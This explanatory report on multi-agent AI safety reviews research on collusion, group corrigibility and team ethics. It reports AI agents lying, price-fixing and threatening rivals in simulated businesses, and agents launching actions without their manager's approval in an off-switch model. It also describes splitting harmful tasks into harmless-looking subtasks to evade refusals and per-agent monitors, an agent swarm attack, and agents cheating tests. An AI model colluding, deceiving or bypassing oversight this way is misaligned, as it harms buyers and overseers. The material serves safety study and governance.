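Developers want agents that cooperate, that others cannot exploit, and that do what the people responsible for them ask. Training agents for one of these qualities can weaken another.

Cooperation can turn into collusion because the same behaviour supports both. An agent that holds back as long as the others do, and responds when one of them stops doing so, can help preserve a forest or keep prices high. Keeping prices high harms buyers outside the group, and an agent trained to cooperate in general may never learn to consider them.

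Training agents to resist exploitation can also make them worse partners. The strict rule in the public-goods game made free-riding unprofitable, but one accidental failure to contribute would have ended cooperation for good. Anderson describes a more serious case. After Anthropic began training Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in Andon Labs' simulated businesses. Anthropic attributed this behavior partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

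Anderson writes that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier ones, and no longer showed the other behaviours. It also did worse at running the business than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects this was because the model's longer reasoning filled its context window more often and made it forget more, rather than because its conduct improved. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a later Claude model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations.

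Even obedient agents may collude or come into conflict, depending on their instructions. An agent that faithfully follows the instruction to maximise profit may join a cartel, and three agents that faithfully followed conflicting instructions sabotaged one another. Anderson also warns that agents trained to withstand pressure from other agents may hold on to their current goal too firmly and become less corrigible, meaning less willing to accept correction from the people responsible for them. An agent may struggle to tell whether "stop what you are doing" comes from its user or from a rival. A reliable way to verify the sender would help it refuse the rival and still obey the user.

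Developers face a similar problem when they divide the reward for group work. If every member of a team gets the same reward, an agent can benefit from the others' work without doing its share. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution discourages this, but Anderson expects it to encourage agents to claim too much credit or hide their work so others cannot copy it.

Rules enforced from outside would make the outcome depend less on an agent's character. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for such rules on the grounds that agents can collude even when each one faithfully pursues the goal it was given. A companion study with the same main title (2026) compared three versions of a Cournot market: one without rules, one in which the agents' instructions forbade collusion, and one in which a separate system recorded the agents' conduct and enforced the rules.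 Enforcement reduced market division compared with both other versions. Such a system can act only on what it measures, so agents might still collude in ways it does not record.

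## Whether safe agents make a safe group

Developers test most AI systems one at a time, including systems that will later work in groups. These tests cover the group only if safety carries over from the members to the whole. Researchers say that a safety property composes if a group has it whenever each of its agents has it when tested alone.

Some properties that hold when each agent runs alone fail when the agents run together. Suppose a warehouse has two fire exits, and at least one must stay clear at all times. Two robots have parking spots in front of different exits, and each follows the rule "park only if the other exit is clear". When an engineer tests them one at a time, each robot finds the other exit clear and parks, which leaves one exit free, so both robots pass. When they run together and check at the same moment, each robot again finds the other exit clear and parks, so both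 exits are blocked.

If each robot stays below two metres a second, the whole group obeys the speed limit. The rule about exits, however, depends on what the robots do in combination. Even the speed limit holds for the group only if the robots drive the same way together as they do alone. A robot that speeds up when others compete for the same job would pass a test on its own but break the limit when working with other robots.

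Agents that would each refuse a harmful task may still carry it out as a group, because each may accept a small part that looks harmless. Anderson describes how GTG-1002, a hacking group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, used Claude for espionage. The hackers had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

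Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, can also fail in a group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for a simple model that extends the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017). In the original game, an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or block the action.

Suppose an agent wants what is best for a person and thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to them. Acting is worth 0 on average. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 5 on average, because a person who knows the true value will allow the good action and block the bad one, so the agent has a reason to defer. In this model, an agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching off.

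People also make mistakes, so the model assumes that the person approves an action worth u with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

The constant β measures how error-prone the person is. If β is 1, the person approves an action worth 1 only 73 per cent of the time. An agent that is confident enough in its action would rather not risk a mistaken refusal. If its belief about the value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits exactly when

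|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents that each control an advertising campaign, with one manager overseeing both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to be worth −0.48. The table shows what agent 1 and agent 2, in that order, expect from each combination of choices:

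| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so both are individually corrigible. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then also does better by launching (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). The only stable outcome is that both launch without asking, although both would expect a better result if they both waited. An agent that waits gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

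An agent's decision depends on how much its action adds once the other agent has acted. Agent 1 expects its campaign to add 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48), or about 0.38, because the campaign would take 40 per cent of the budget from one the agent thinks is bad. The variance of this gain is 0.32, so by the formula above, the agent would wait only if the expected gain were 0.16 or less.

Corrigible agents do form a corrigible group if the joint value is the sum of their separate values. The other agents' contributions are then the same whatever one agent does, so they cancel out when it compares its options. This holds for any number of agents, but a small departure from a plain sum can break it. If an agent expects its campaign to be worth 0.40 alone, and running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, the expected value becomes 0.55 and the agent no longer waits. Agrawal and colleagues report the same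 failure with many other ways of combining values, although their plots cover only the weighted average.

The failure also depends on the manager sometimes making mistakes. If the manager always chose the best available outcome, waiting could never be worse than acting, because the manager could still choose whatever acting would have produced.

"Incorrigible" has a broad meaning in this work. It includes an agent that scraps its own campaign without asking, which is usually less dangerous than acting without permission. It also includes groups that might well wait. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two countries' cyber-defence systems during a crisis. Each side gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. It is stable for both to wait and also for both to act, and the group counts as incorrigible because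 both might act.

The result shows that tests of individual corrigibility cannot guarantee a corrigible group, but it does not show how often groups fail. The model has two agents and one overseer. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and do not change their beliefs. They also calculate expected values exactly, which language models may not do. The agents can launch a campaign without the manager's approval, but a firm could prevent this by requiring the manager's password for every launch.

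There is little other work on this question. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) studied two-player games in which an agent can always ask a person for supervision. For a version in which the agent defends against an adversary, they work out what the defender must believe about the game and human rationality to stay corrigible.

### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

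Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, provide a broader classification of what can go wrong. They distinguish three failure modes by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate when cooperation would benefit them all.
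- Collusion: agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as in a market.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination by training two language models on different driving conventions. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and the other learned to pull over to the left, which the researchers describe as the Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each model followed its own rule correctly, so testing either model on its own country's rules would have shown no errors.

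The seven risk factors are conditions that can lead to any of the three failures. Most of them have appeared in earlier examples:

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things | Two sub-agents each read one of two conflicting revenue figures |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections have large effects | A shared library spreads false proofs |
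| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | Users switch to selfish agents that earn more |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions to one another feed on themselves | Agents flood a job queue with requests |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot rely on promises, or make harmful ones | A seller undercuts a price it had agreed with rivals |
| Emergent agency | The group has goals or abilities that no member has | A termite colony builds a mound |
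| Multi-agent security | Groups create new ways to attack and new targets | Hackers split an attack into harmless-looking parts |

The categories overlap. The attack in the last row depended on giving each agent only part of the information, which is also an information asymmetry. The classification is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to assign each incident a single cause. It does not rank the risks by likelihood. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the classification, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet appeared. Several have appeared since, including the unauthorised coordination in the attack on Hugging Face.

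### Goals and abilities that no member has

Emergent agency, the most speculative of the seven factors, covers both abilities and goals. For example, a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. To decide whether a group also has goals, Hammond and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether attributing a goal to something helps predict its behaviour. Attributing the goal of building a mound to the colony helps predict what it will do, though the same goal may predict little about a single termite.

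There is some evidence that certain abilities appear only when models are combined. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Erik Jones and others with two language models, a capable one that refused harmful requests and a weaker one whose safeguards no longer worked. Alone, each model succeeded in producing code with a security hole less than 3 per cent of the time. Together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time, with the capable model doing the difficult but harmless parts. However, the combination had no goal of its own, since the attackers chose the goal and the experiment depended on dividing the work between the models.

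Evidence for group goals is weaker. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that gradually shift users' political views, although each bot only filters unpopular posts or tries to keep users engaged. As of February 2025, they knew of no real example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

The Hugging Face attack is the most plausible case so far. Anderson suggests that contact with other agents may have made each agent behave worse, or that the swarm may itself have been an agent with worse goals than its members. The second description has some predictive value. We would expect a group with its own goal to rebuild a message board it had lost, and some of its members to sacrifice their own tasks for the rest, and both happened. But the agents' shared predicament and their inclination to help peers could explain the same events without a group goal.

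The main objection to treating these agents as one is that they were only copies of a few models with shared notes, not the unified mind that "swarm" suggests. The agents used separate message boards and made conflicting claims to equipment, which supports this objection. Some agents called themselves a "swarm", but a language model may use the word just because it often appears in writing about groups of agents.

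Whether to treat a group as one agent depends on the purpose. Studying the individual agents, their training and the messages they read is more useful for understanding why an attack began. Treating the group as one agent can help an operator stop an attack in progress, because if only one agent is shut down, another can read its notes and continue. The operator would have to stop all the agents and remove the notes. One possible test for a group goal is to replace the members with agents running a different model and keep the notes. If the project continued, its goal would depend less on the original members than on the records and division of work they had left.

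Anderson also argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than individual agents. Agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they have more reason to recruit others. Such goals may also spread more within a swarm, and swarms with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to shut them down. Anderson acknowledges the evidence is mixed. The Hugging Face agents sought help after getting stuck, but the swarm kept to the modest goal of passing its test. The argument also assumes that agents differ in their goals, and copies of one model on the same task may differ very little.

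### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a group. The study compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to advise a client. These were based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, for instance over discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

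In the consultancy, agents with different roles exchanged emails, and one wrote the final proposal. The single agent was given a list of the same roles and told to simulate a discussion between them, so that role-playing alone would not explain the difference. A language model scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, defined as following the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude.

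With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. One request came from a bank that earned most from poorer customers who kept extending their loans. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans, scoring 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

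Refusals explain only part of the gap. Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on the seven-point scale, and 2.27 points higher when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also scored those from single agents higher, at 0.72 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. These raters were not ethics specialists, and their scores agreed only moderately with the language model's (a correlation of 0.57).

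Shen and colleagues found two main reasons in the transcripts. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Agents with broader roles raised concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. In one news project, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although it had itself written a more balanced method.

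Some of these failures look more like poor coordination than bad values. In another run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked misleading articles higher. As a result, 88 per cent of the top 50 recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. Both systems exceeded the 5 per cent limit.

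The size of the gap depended on the model. The table shows how much lower teams scored for ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The newer model almost eliminated the average gap between single agents and teams on consultancy and sepsis treatment. On news recommendations, the gap stayed the same because single agents and teams improved equally. A few Opus 4.5 teams still wrote very unethical proposals for a car factory and an election campaign, and averages can hide rare failures like these.

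OpenAI's models mostly showed no such gap. Single GPT-4.1 agents already scored poorly on ethics, so teams had less room to do worse. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their teams did not work well enough for a useful comparison.

Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model's good conduct does not carry over to a team. They chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so a system that pursues the client's goal more effectively will tend to score lower for ethics. The ignored objections are stronger evidence than the ethics scores that teamwork itself caused harm, because a single agent has no other agents to leave it out of the discussion.

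Weaker evidence comes from groups that mix different models. The company Emergence simulated towns of language-model agents and reported that agents that followed the rules with copies of the same model broke them when other models were present. If so, testing a model only with copies of itself could miss how it behaves around other models. But Emergence has a commercial interest in the subject, it ran few simulations, and press reports give inconsistent figures. The result is a good reason to test mixed groups, but it does not show how common the problem is.

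### Testing and governing whole groups

The obvious response is to test groups as well as their members, but developers' system cards include few such tests. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that, apart from some basic tests of what groups could do in the card for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent test in any system card was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. It can reveal misconduct such as price-fixing, but it covers only one kind of situation. The later card for Opus 5.5 compares teams of different sizes, but it measures what they can achieve, not how ethically they behave.

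No developer can test every possible group. Ten models can form 715 different groups of four if a group can include the same model more than once, and that is before counting different roles, tools and instructions. Testing the group a company plans to use is more practical, including with one dishonest member or one broken connection. Developers can also test common situations, such as one agent objecting while the others want to continue.

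Monitoring each agent separately leaves a similar gap. Anderson cites research by Makins and others which found that it does not detect an attack split into parts that each look harmless. A monitor therefore has to see the combined work. Anderson also recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family, because a copy of the agents' own model might fail in the same circumstances.

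Limiting shared channels can stop agents from copying a cheat, but it can also hide mistakes. In Shen and colleagues' news task, the documentation and the code contradicted each other because neither agent saw the other's work. Any limit should still let agents see one another's objections and the work their own must match.

Other measures change the group's rules without changing its members. The two warehouse robots would be safe if they had to reserve permission to park and the system gave it to only one at a time. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing work so that the combined value of the agents' actions is roughly the sum of their separate values, because a group of corrigible agents is then corrigible too. In their advertising example, a firm could come closer to this by giving each campaign its own budget. The earlier market experiment showed that enforced rules can work better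 than telling agents not to collude, but someone needs the authority to enforce them.

Who has that authority is the subject of Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They distinguish three settings:

- Singular governance: one organisation controls all the agents, as when an insurer runs its own system for processing claims. It can change or stop any of them.
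- Federated governance: several organisations use a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. Each can control only its own agents, so safety depends partly on those rules.
- Open environments: agents meet on the public internet, where no central authority governs them all. Safety then depends largely on public infrastructure and collective action.

This framework helps a company see where its control ends. For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act, and they describe the gap where nobody can. They do not recommend specific policies, and they leave out cases where people break the agreed rules, so the framework does not cover attackers such as GTG-1002. Controlling every agent is also not enough by itself. OpenAI controlled all the agents that attacked Hugging Face but did not stop them in time.

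A more distant concern is that general intelligence might arise from many specialised systems before any single model has it. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed that future AI could consist of many narrow services. Hammond and colleagues warn that a combination of such services may lack the limits that make each one safe. For example, separate tools that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals could together design dangerous compounds. A safety test designed to find a single highly capable model would miss this risk, so companies would also need to test what their connected tools can do together.

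There is still a good case that improving individual models matters most. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly removed the average ethics gap on two of Shen and colleagues' three kinds of task, without any new rules for the team. More recent models have also been better at settling conflicts and reporting a faulty test when they saw a teammate cheat. In the DeepMind case, the first agent to cheat found the flaw by itself, so a more honest model might have prevented the problem. Better models also improve every group that uses them, including groups on the open internet that nobody oversees as a whole.

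On the news task, Opus 4.5 produced less misinformation than Opus 4.1, both alone and in teams. But its teams still did worse than its single agents, and the gap was as large as it had been with Opus 4.1. A developer who tested only single agents would have seen the improvement but not the gap.
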